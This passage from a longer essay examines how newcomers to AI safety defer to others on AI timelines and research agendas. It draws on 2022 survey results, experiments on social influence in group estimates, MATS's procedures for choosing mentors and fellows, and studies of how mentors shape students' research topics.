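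The large number who named themselves is the hardest result to interpret. People disagree about where deference ends, and someone who had put a few of their own numbers into Cotra's model could honestly have answered "myself". Clarke also thought that people with inside views might have been keener to respond, because having one is "cool". One reader replied that even in an anonymous survey, people might claim an inside view to avoid admitting to themselves that they lacked one. They suggested reading the results as showing whom people claim to defer to. Another reader thought they had probably answered "inside view", but wrote that what they had, in hindsight, was confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

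The survey closed before ChatGPT came out, and AI has changed so much since then that the results are best read as history. No later survey appears to have asked the same question. There are some signs of whom people follow now, but only from a few individuals. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and to engineers there and at the evaluation group METR. She reasoned that they understand the same arguments but have much more hands-on experience with the best models. Anyone who still followed Cotra would be indirectly following Greenblatt, and a newcomer who consulted both would count part of his opinion twice.

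Prominent forecasters also read each other's work before it is published. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6 percent chance that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, as the AI company Anthropic has publicly predicted. It thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and five others for comments or discussion. Such comments catch mistakes, and nothing suggests that anyone changed their forecast to agree. But if Redwood, Cotra and Kokotajlo hold similar views, they may not have reached them independently.

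The same problem affects surveys of leaders. In February 2026 the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from people invited to an event, 59 of whom agreed to publication. The median respondent gave an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Some readers questioned how independent the answers were, since attendees had been sharing memos that argued for particular priorities. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before engaging with the memos and had thought about the questions earlier, but accepted that some would have been influenced. Another reader noted that people who doubt that powerful AI is near seldom become AI safety leaders, which is the selection problem Garfinkel had warned of. These concerns don't make 2033 a bad estimate,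 but they do make it weaker evidence than 59 independent answers would be.

### Saying where a number came from

As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people without their own view of timelines say whom they defer to and how, and that anyone who asks for a date also ask how the other person arrived at it. In one of his sample answers, a person adopts Cotra's timelines because nobody else seems to have thought about the question as much. In another, a person has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Bio Anchors, got a median of 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. If the graduate's three friends had answered like this, she would have learned at once that they were all relying on one report.

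Evan Gaensbauer, replying to Clarke, described how hard it could be to trace a forecast to its source. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach some milestone, saying that smart people they trusted believed it. He asked a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer no longer remembered the milestone, but AI reached it about a year later, so everyone who had deferred was right. However, they were all relying on one well-placed person's opinion, and someone who heard the forecast from all of them could easily have become much more confident than one opinion justifies.

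Asking for reasons does not fully solve the problem. Another commenter, who posts as Emrik, warned that someone who hears "AI is N years away because of these technical facts" may think the facts persuaded them when they just trusted the speaker. Clarke admitted he had done this many times. Newcomers also hear a skewed selection of arguments, since people mostly repeat the ones they found convincing. A newcomer could test herself by asking what she would believe if the same facts had come from someone she didn't admire, though she might find it hard to answer honestly.

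A third commenter, Aaron Mai, suggested an experiment to measure how much weight people in effective altruism give to other people's opinions. Researchers would ask participants for their probability on some claim, show them the probability given by an expert or a layperson, and then ask again. The 2022 survey could not measure this weight because it collected only names.

People who do have a view of their own have to decide how much to include other people's opinions when they state it. In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that because well-informed people disagree so much, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His own median was 2038, with an 80 percent range from three years to a hundred years away. This is an all-things-considered belief, because the range is wide partly to account for disagreement among other experts.

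Greenblatt replied with much earlier dates. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. He added that he usually states probabilities fairly close to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid starting a cascade of deference. Deferring would make his range a little wider and his median a little later. He admitted that he could not cleanly separate his independent view from the one he would hold after deferring, because he had formed his view by talking to many people.

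Ord's and Greenblatt's figures differ in more than their definitions. Ord's already takes other experts' views into account, so a newcomer who averaged the two figures would count those experts twice if she had also consulted them herself. Greenblatt's practice of reporting his own view, without adjusting for what others think, suits her better if she plans to combine several forecasts. If she plans to copy a single number and act on it, a forecaster's all-things-considered estimate is the better choice. Forecasters therefore have a reason to publish both, although few readers would remember which was which.

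People sometimes keep their views private. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 dispute about Open Philanthropy's old forecasts, one participant recalled a private 2018 talk given by roughly two people who worked closely with the funder on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that saying so would draw others into building AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of one event, but if it is accurate, newcomers at the time could not have learned what some of the best-connected people believed, however carefully they asked.

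### What experiments on group estimates imply

Psychologists and economists can test these worries on questions with known answers. Anderson and Holt found in the 1990s that cascades form in the laboratory, sometimes after misleading early evidence. But people in AI safety mostly exchange numbers, so experiments in which group members see each other's estimates resemble their situation more closely.

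In one of these, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's answers. The researchers paid students for accuracy, not for agreement.

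When students saw others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. It improved slightly, which Lorenz and colleagues attributed to a quirk of their questions. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider using that range as a guide would have been more likely to miss it. The students also grew more confident than those who had answered alone.

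Deferring did help the individual students a little. For squared errors, the error of a group's average equals the average member's error minus the spread of the estimates, so if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate. But anyone who already had the group's average gained almost nothing from the students' deference.

Lorenz and colleagues left leaders and persuasion out of their experiment, so it does not test what happens when a few forecasters are central. It does show that seeing other people's numbers is enough to narrow the range of estimates. Forecasters who discuss drafts with each other influence one another far more than the students in the experiment could, so a newcomer should be slow to treat a narrow range among them as a sign that the date is well known. The students' estimates also shifted so that the truth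 lay closer to the edge of their range, and this effect was larger when they saw only the average than when they saw every answer. This is a reason to publish individual forecasts alongside any community average.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how central figures affect a group's estimates. They asked people in groups of 40 to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar, and each person could revise their answer twice. In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In 13 star-shaped groups, one randomly chosen person was connected to everybody, and the other 39 saw only that person's answer.

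In the decentralised groups, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of people's first guesses, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. In control groups whose members revised alone, it barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. This seems to be because people with worse first guesses changed their answers more, so the average moved towards the more accurate guesses. The result is encouraging for a community in which people compare notes widely, and it weakens any general claim that influence makes a crowd less accurate. But it depends on people having some sense of how good their own guess is, and nobody has shown that they do for AI timelines.

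In the star-shaped groups, whether accuracy improved depended on the central person's first answer. When that answer was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The central person's answer was on the truth's side in 30 estimates and on the other side in 27, about what chance would produce. Choosing a central person with a good record would not have helped much, since people who were accurate on one kind of question were hardly more likely to be accurate on another.

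In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) went on to call centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq and colleagues disagree that decentralised groups are always better. They reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with a total of 2,885 participants, and found that centralised influence helped when a few of the first guesses were enormous. Those guesses distort a plain average, and a central person is unlikely to have made one of them. AI timelines can be distorted in the same way, since a handful of people who expect transformative AI in 2200 can make the average date decades later. Using the median would remove most of this distortion without giving anyone central influence.

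Respondents in 2022 named several forecasters, and often themselves, so AI safety was not a star network with one person at the centre. People followed Cotra because she had spent a long time on the question, which made her more likely than a random participant to pull the group in the right direction. There is a little evidence that she did. In the 2025 dispute, a participant recalled that Bio Anchors had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. The participant concluded that the superforecasters and the wider world had massively underestimated AI progress.

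Yudkowsky, though, had told Cotra at the time that her dates were too late. The star-shaped groups suggest that both could be right about her influence. If transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, her median of 2050 will have been more than a decade too late. It will still have improved the forecasts of readers who had expected nothing before 2100, but worsened those of readers who already expected 2035.

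## How fellowships match newcomers to mentors and their research agendas

Changing a research agenda takes longer than changing a forecast, because it usually means changing projects and colleagues, and sometimes employers. The graduate who had a week to choose between lie detection and monitoring was therefore making a more lasting choice than someone who adopts a friend's AI timelines. Most of the field's agendas were already unavailable to her when that week began, because she had heard about AI safety from particular people, applied to a fellowship that had picked its mentors in advance, and been accepted by only one group of those mentors.

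### Where newcomers first hear about the field

In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied how people encounter AI safety. They treat the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask what keeps it going. They examined online community-building (forums and career advice), forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry its ideas into the wider debate about AI.

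In one illustration, a computer science student worried about the ethics of technology joins a university group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds forums about AI and the future of humanity, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. After taking a job building language models, the student spends spare time reading safety papers from the same forums. The student has learned from one community what the problem is, which careers help and which papers matter. If a mentor later says the same things, the student may take it as confirmation, although the mentor may have learned them from the same forums.

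Ahmed and colleagues describe these channels but don't measure how many newcomers pass through them or how much the channels change people's minds. They also chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more inward-looking than other young fields. In a three-comment thread on LessWrong, one reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main takeaway, but nobody disputed the paper's claims.

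In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), MATS co-founder Ryan Kidd wrote that the program at the time advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on the job boards of an introductory course and a careers charity, and on the two forums. He wanted applicants who already cared about catastrophic risk from AI, and MATS required them to know roughly as much as the introductory course taught. Most fellows had therefore absorbed similar arguments before they met a mentor.

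Fellowships now draw from a wider pool of applicants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and MATS's *Summer 2025* says applicants need no previous experience of AI safety. Newcomers without that experience bring fewer opinions adopted from others, but they also have less knowledge to help them choose among research agendas.

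### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS decides which agendas to offer before it chooses any fellows. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and together wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. Daniel Filan, writing for MATS, described its procedure as a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects, with staff overseeing each step. Filan said MATS works this way because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety.

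MATS staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most rated only applicants in fields they knew, and the median applicant received four reviews. MATS generally accepted anyone whose average rating was 7 out of 10 or higher. It then chose some applicants rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to correct for any bias in its sample of advisers. In neglected areas, staff paid special attention to the ratings of specialist advisers.

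Kidd has since referred to a "research diversity metric" in mentor selection, but neither he nor Filan has published a formula. Under the documented rule, an agent foundations researcher rated 6 could be chosen over an interpretability researcher rated 6.8, but normally not over one rated 7.1. An applicant rated below 5 would normally be rejected. With four reviews, one adviser who gives a 3 instead of an 8 lowers the average by 1.25 points, which could turn a sure acceptance into a discretionary one. One adviser's opinion of an agenda can therefore decide whether any fellow works on it.

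Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of the mentors MATS accepted than of those who applied, while researchers working on evaluations, oversight and control made up a larger share. The advisers may have been correcting an oversupply of interpretability, or they may have preferred other work. One reader told Filan that such aggregate figures were hard to judge, and that people would trust the process more if MATS gave specifics or listed names.

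Competition among mentors for places at MATS has become much stiffer since the program began. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post, Kidd reported that MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27 percent for winter 2026. In the discussion below the post, a critic complained that MATS had dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint was about two people, both of whom he thought did important research. He said MATS had relied on feedback from past fellows and on its selection committee, which included experts in the two mentors' field.

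The critic then softened, calling MATS the best-run organisation they had encountered, but still held that it is "easy to shirk responsibility by deferring to committees". Kidd's defence is reasonable, since a staff member who overruled the specialists would need a reason to think they were wrong. But a newcomer who trusts MATS to choose sensible agendas is mostly trusting a dozen advisers whose names she doesn't know.

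### How applicants end up in a stream

Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and then apply to streams within them. MATS compares the process to applying to doctoral supervisors. Applicants may apply to as many streams as they like, but each application can take hours. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant who posts as yeedrag recorded spending 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on stream applications, without getting an offer. Someone with a full-time job can explore only a few agendas when applications take this long.

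Kidd reports that MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who began the first stage. Among those who completed every stage, about 7 percent got in. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied, 1,059 of them reached the stage of applying to particular streams, and MATS made about 120 offers.

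These last figures come from MATS's May analysis of how it selects fellows (MATS, 2026). The analysis has no named author, but it is evidently the organisation's own work, since it uses private applicant records, makes recommendations for the next selection round and refers by first name to the programme manager who runs applications. It covers the first cohort in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before streams made their choices. Previously, each stream reviewed its own applicants.

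A referee inside the field helped applicants more than any other kind. According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, at least one stream wanted 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 percent of those who did not. Because such referees may know the strongest candidates, MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at mentors' ratings of fellows in the previous cohort. Fellows with a referee at a safety organisation scored slightly higher, at 7.65 against 7.31, but knowing about the referee did not improve predictions of these ratings based on the central reviewers' scores. The comparison covers fewer than 90 people, all of whom had already got in, so it would probably miss a modest benefit.

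Applicants' opinions about AI risk also predicted success. The application asked people to rank risks from AI, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1 percent of applicants in the best-matching fifth were wanted by at least one stream, compared with 3.8 percent in the worst-matching fifth. Calculated from the figures for each fifth, the average score was about 69 among all applicants and about 77 among those wanted by at least one stream.

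Before any mentor has taught them, successful applicants to MATS already agree with the program about AI risk more than unsuccessful ones do. This is a measured example of selection in the sense introduced earlier. The difference does not show that reviewers rejected people for dissenting, because someone who has studied the field may both rank risks in the expected order and write a stronger application. Either way, agreement within a cohort on which risks matter most is weaker evidence for that view than it seems.

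Applicants' skills also affect which research agenda they join. Interpretability streams strongly favoured applicants who were good at mathematics, while control and oversight streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. A gifted mathematician may therefore end up in interpretability even if she has no opinion about whether it will work.

Fellows often join a stream other than the one they most wanted. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined their fourth choice or lower, and 18 joined a stream that was not on their list, often because they had not submitted one. At least 50 of the 108 therefore joined a stream they had ranked below another, so their placement is weak evidence of which agenda they thought best.

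### From research plan to job

Fellows differ in how much freedom they have to choose their projects. According to one mentor's page on the MATS website, fellows will choose among projects the mentor proposes and should not expect to pursue their own ideas. MATS says that fellows in the Anthropic stream may pitch their own projects alongside those that the company's researchers pitch. In a January post for applicants, MATS (2026) said that most fellows define an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks.

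The research plan gives fellows a formal reason to question that project. Under the rules Kidd described in 2023, fellows submitted the plan a month into the programme, and it had to name the danger it addressed, explain how the research would help, and list planned outputs and deadlines. In winter 2023–24, alumni gave the plans a median grade of 76 out of 100, according to MATS. A good grade does not show that a fellow has reached her own view, since a clear summary of her mentor's reasons might score just as well. But in the 2026 analysis, reviews of such plans correlated only weakly with mentors' evaluations, so reviewers seem to notice something other than what pleases mentors.

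Fellows also have a career reason not to spend long on these questions. In the November 2025 discussion, a MATS mentor recalled spending a three-month internship in 2017 sitting around and thinking about AI safety. The mentor came away with some blog posts and, they believed, a habit of deeper thought. They had since begun choosing fellows who would be happy to work that way, but noted that even when mentors want careful thinking, fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily assess. An applicant with no technical background replied that most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis, which had made the applicant doubt whether to apply at all.

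After the 10 to 12 weeks of MATS's main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About three quarters of fellows continue, and the extension accounts for about 60 percent of all the time fellows spend in MATS. A choice made within a week can thus fill more than a year. MATS decides on extensions using the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. A fellow who loses faith in interpretability in week eight may therefore hesitate to tell her mentor. The pressure is probably mild, though, because MATS accepts about 80 percent of those who apply to continue.

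In its call for the winter 2026 cohort, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded an organisation in the area. Kidd estimated that 22 percent of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, and that about 2 percent work on making models more capable at leading AI companies.

Mentors also help some fellows get their next job. Of the 123 alumni who responded to a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Respondents were probably more successful and engaged than other alumni. The survey recorded where they worked, but the published results do not show whether they still worked on their mentors' agendas.

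Employers currently reward people who stay with an existing agenda. When MATS Research interviewed employers, technical organisations strongly preferred researchers it calls "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within established agendas, and had less use for "Connectors", who create new research paradigms. Some interviewees also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A newcomer could therefore go from application to job without anyone finding out whether she can judge an agenda for herself.

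Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day execution. If they are right, fellowships that train people to extend a mentor's agenda are preparing them for work that AI will increasingly do. But employers' forecasts of their own hiring may be poor. A reader asked how well a similar report from 2024 had held up, and the author replied that nobody at MATS had explicitly checked.

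### Whether fellows defer too much

Kidd's 2023 post responded to the criticism that fellows might adopt their mentors' assumptions uncritically and so lower the quality of thinking in the field. He wrote that MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without taking the conclusions on trust. Apart from the research plan, the main safeguard he described was contact with people other than the mentor. Fellows saw far more of their peers than of their mentors. They usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to split streams up for housing and discussion groups, and it invited seminar speakers who disagreed with each other. Several fellows had changed mentors when their research interests diverged from their mentor's.

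These measures fit what the group experiments found, since hearing several people's views protects a newcomer from a mistaken mentor better than hearing only that mentor's. The fellows who changed mentors are the most concrete evidence of independent judgement, because they acted on a disagreement. But "several" fellows could mean three out of sixty or out of six hundred, and Kidd reported no measure of how much fellows deferred. Mixed housing might also lead a whole cohort to converge on the same opinions if most of its members share the same background. Deferring too little is a risk too, because fellows who learn mainly from other newcomers may repeat mistakes that an experienced researcher would have spotted in minutes.

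The argument resumed in November 2025 over a different issue. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, replied to Kidd that half of fellows at the end of a recent programme "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk". He thought they might be better machine learning researchers than those in early cohorts, but that they contributed less to the field. Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience, but he agreed that the average fellow now probably spends much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. He thought this was good and attributed it to a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors.

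Kidd also argued that fellows' technical ability had consistently risen, citing mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a timed coding test. Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed, but called the change "a feature, not a bug", since many good mentors believe that people can learn strategy and research judgement on the job. Like the employers, he thought strategic knowledge might become more important again as AI replaces Iterators.

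MATS's later analysis weakens part of Kidd's case. It found that average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026, and that the coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of fellows. Ratings may have risen in earlier years, and the relation is weak partly because mentors rated only the people who got in. Neither the ratings nor the coding test can test Habryka's claim, because a fellow can code very well and impress a mentor without being able to say how AI could cause a catastrophe.

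The best testimony comes from someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts. This person had met fellows in the eighth who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but believed that most were very concerned. In an informal poll, a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky's new book about the danger. That suggests Habryka identified a real group but overstated its size. The same person proposed testing applicants, without internet access, on basic questions such as why training might lead an AI to seek power. Giving fellows such a test on the first and last days of the programme would nearly settle the dispute.

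People also disagreed about how much it would matter if Habryka were right. The mentor who valued quiet thinking was not convinced that technical researchers need to care about existential risk, and would rather have people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works. A fellow can run a useful experiment for a mentor without being able to defend the agenda. Shah's argument about carrying out a mentor's plan supports this, as long as the mentor is there to supply what the fellow lacks. The risk comes later, when that fellow starts an organisation or mentors others and has to decide which problems deserve attention without having learned how to judge that.

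### How an agenda could reproduce itself

Fellowships can help an agenda grow faster than its rivals even if nobody finds it more convincing. Its mentors train fellows, some of whom stay with the agenda and later become mentors. Suppose agendas A and B each begin with ten mentors. In each generation, meaning the time it takes a fellow to become a mentor, the number of mentors doubles for A and grows by 50% for B.

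| Generation | Mentors in A | Mentors in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| 2 | 40 | 22.5 | 64% |
| 3 | 80 | 33.75 | 70% |

Someone who arrives in the third generation finds that about 70 percent of mentors work on A, and might reasonably suppose that most experts judged it better. To see what else could explain it, suppose that existing mentors carry on, that each trains m fellows in a generation, that a share k of those fellows stay with the agenda, and that a share p of those who stay become mentors. The growth factor is then:

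1 + m × k × p

If each of A's mentors trains ten fellows, half of the fellows stay and a fifth of those who stay become mentors, the factor is 1 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.0. B's factor would be 1.5 if its mentors trained as many fellows but only a quarter stayed, or if half stayed but each mentor trained only five. In the second case, both agendas keep the same share of their fellows, and A grows faster only because each of its mentors trains more of them.

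The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With growth factors of 1.6 and 1.5, A's share after three generations would be only 55 percent. The result also depends on where people go when they leave an agenda. Suppose A keeps half its fellows and B a quarter, but everyone who leaves one agenda joins the other and is just as likely to become a mentor there. A's share then levels off at 60 percent instead of climbing towards 100. Changes of mentor during a fellowship, which Kidd offered as evidence of independent thinking, would slow an agenda's growth in the same way.

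Mentor selection can also interrupt the process. Interpretability featured in 52 percent of fellows' presentations in winter 2023–24, yet a year later MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. New mentors also come from outside. In the 2025 discussion, Kidd reminded Nanda, by then one of the field's most influential mentors, that Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. But the advisers who rate new mentors are established researchers, so applicants may be approved more easily if many established researchers already work on their agenda.

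MATS has published some of the numbers needed to make the example realistic. In summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or about 1.7 fellows per mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 per mentor. MATS moved to three programmes a year in 2026, so each mentor could train more fellows in a generation even while taking fewer at a time. The share of alumni who stay in AI safety, 80 percent, puts a rough ceiling on k, because people who leave the field can't stay with a safety agenda.

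Nobody appears to have published the share of fellows who stay with their mentor's agenda or the share of alumni who become mentors, either overall or by agenda. Individual cases show that some fellows go on to guide other researchers, but not how common this is. According to MATS, Marius Hobbhahn went through its programme, founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and returned as a mentor. One of the fellows who worked with him on monitoring AI systems now guides other people's research as a member of the MATS staff in London.

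MATS could probably estimate both shares, since its 2026 analysis already draws on application records and alumni publications. It could compare the topics of alumni's papers with those of their former mentors, and count how many alumni later apply to mentor. The preference lists would make the comparison more informative. If fellows placed in their fourth-choice stream stayed with its agenda nearly as often as those who got their first choice, that would suggest that working on an agenda keeps people in it, through persuasion or through the skills and contacts they gain. If they returned to the agenda they had ranked first, selection would explain more of the agreement between mentors and their former fellows.

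## What working near other researchers does to the choice of topic

Researchers who study other sciences have looked for cases where, as with the fellows placed in their fourth-choice stream, something other than shared interests brought people together.

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, quotes the economist Robert Solow, who expected to make his career in statistics and probability models. Solow's office happened to be near Paul Samuelson's. The two talked regularly and became friends, and Solow's interests moved towards "more straight economics", for which both men won Nobel prizes. Solow thought the location of his office had a major influence on his career. He may be right, but nobody can know what he would have studied in a different office.

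### Separating influence from selection

The same difficulty affects any comparison of mentors with their former students. Suppose that 60 percent of an interpretability mentor's former fellows still work on interpretability five years later, against 20 percent of fellows from other streams. Some of that 40-point gap comes from fellows who would have worked on interpretability under any mentor. A fairer comparison would use applicants who ranked the same stream first but ended up elsewhere. If 45 percent of those applicants now work on interpretability, the mentor's influence explains about 15 of the 40 points. Even that figure would be too high if the mentor had picked the keenest applicants.

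Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, say that randomly assigning mentors is impossible in real scientific careers, because it could harm the students. Eesley and Wang, in *Social Influence in Career Choice*, report an experiment where less was at stake, in an entrepreneurship class. Some students were randomly given an entrepreneur as a mentor, and others a mentor who was not one. Students with an entrepreneur were more likely to choose entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents were not entrepreneurs. The students had chosen the class but not the kind of mentor, so selection cannot explain the difference. The result also suggests that mentors have most influence on people who know least about a career beforehand, and many newcomers to AI safety know little about the field.

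When researchers can't run an experiment, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, an event that changes who works near whom for reasons unrelated to their research topics. They compare people the event affected with people it did not. For example, two laboratories might share 10 percent of their references before they become neighbours and 15 percent afterwards. If pairs that stayed apart went from 10 to 13 percent over the same years, perhaps because everyone had started citing the same new method, only 2 of the 5 points can be due to closeness.

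### Laboratories with new neighbours

In 1997 the Jussieu campus in Paris began removing asbestos from its buildings. The work forced laboratories to move in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. Catalini tracked the laboratories through 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010. The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories in the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

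Before the moves, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as other pairs, but this was weak evidence that closeness mattered because the campus had grouped laboratories by field. Catalini therefore compared each pair with itself before and after a move, and with other pairs over the same years. Becoming neighbours made a pair about 3.5 times as likely to write a paper together. The absolute change was small. Only 0.4 percent of all pairs collaborated in a typical year, the move added about 1.5 percentage points, and most new neighbours still published nothing together.

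After five or more years as neighbours, the laboratories also became 20 percent more similar in the references they cited, even though Catalini left out their joint papers. He scored similarity from 0 (no references in common) to 1 (identical citation patterns). The average pair scored 0.17, so a 20 percent rise would take it to about 0.2. Pairs that the moves separated grew less similar, although they had been unusually similar in the two years before.

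This is good evidence that closeness affects what scientists study, and not just whom they write papers with. Laboratories were not assigned their locations at random, and an influential one might have obtained the neighbours it wanted. But if many had done so, collaboration would probably have started to rise before the moves, and it rose only two years or more afterwards. Similarity in references also began to rise about two years after a move, but that rise became statistically clear earlier than the rise in collaboration. Some influence therefore probably came through conversation before any joint project.

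Becoming neighbours had the largest effect on collaboration between laboratories whose topics had been far apart, and these pairs produced most of the highly cited joint papers that followed. It had no clear effect on collaboration between laboratories that already cited similar work, presumably because they knew about each other from conferences and journals.

Moving apart did not clearly reduce collaboration between laboratories that had been neighbours. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes that being physically close is very important for starting working relationships but much less so for keeping them. A brief meeting can be enough to start one. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which scientists at one university were randomly put in the same room for a 90-minute information-sharing session. Those who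 shared a room were 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant together.

### What students take from an adviser

A student usually has much more contact with an adviser than with the laboratory next door, but also chooses the adviser. Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, observe that people tend to match on the few characteristics that matter most for the relationship. A young biologist might choose an adviser for his research without considering his attitude to business. If the students of advisers who patent their discoveries later do the same, and did not choose their advisers for that reason, influence is a better explanation than selection. Azoulay and his co-authors found this pattern among academic scientists, who tended to adopt their advisers' orientation towards commercial work.

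The argument fits fellowships well. The graduate may choose a mentor because she likes his work on lie detection. She probably does not choose him for his views on AI timelines, a particular AI company or which funders have good judgement, but she will hear all of these over lunch. If she leaves sharing those views, that is better evidence of influence than her continued interest in interpretability, which she had when she applied. A survey meant to measure influence in AI safety should therefore ask about opinions that played no part in matching fellows with mentors.

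Advisers' influence on research topics may not be good for students' careers. Ma and colleagues studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors with matching records on 11 measures, such as citations, productivity and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a major scientific prize. They looked at students who had graduated before the prize was awarded, so it could not have attracted them to the mentor.

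After adjustment for other differences, students of the future prizewinners were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes themselves. Students were more successful the more their topics differed from the mentor's, and the smaller the share of their papers they wrote with the mentor. The log odds of winning a prize were 1.5 lower for students who wrote all their papers with the mentor than for those who wrote none, which means their odds were about 22 percent as high. If a student who wrote no papers with the mentor had a 1 percent chance of a prize, one who wrote all of them with the mentor would have a chance of roughly 0.2 percent.

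These last results are less convincing than the comparison between mentors, because the students chose whether to leave the mentor's topic, and the most able may have been the most likely to leave. The share of joint papers also partly reflects how long someone stays in research. A student who writes four papers with an adviser and then quits has a share of 100 percent, while one who goes on to write 96 more without the adviser has a share of 4 percent. Ma and colleagues adjusted for students' citations and number of co-authors, which should reduce this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

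Another study, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, looked at biomedical researchers who had one mentor for their doctorate and another afterwards. They were more likely to get an independent research position if the two mentors' publications had little in common. Among those who got such a position, however, the ones whose work resembled their doctoral mentor's trained more researchers. If the same holds in AI safety, people who stay close to a mentor's agenda will train more of the next generation, even if people who combine two agendas are more likely to get independent positions. This would raise the agenda's growth factor in the model of how agendas reproduce. But the study is observational, and training more people may be easier in a large, established subfield.

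Mentors may also fail to recognise the value of students who leave their topic. Ma and colleagues cite an older study of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly chose as their most successful protégés people with essentially the same careers as their own. A fellow who needs a reference from a mentor with this tendency would do better to stay on the mentor's topic, whatever the results on prizes suggest.

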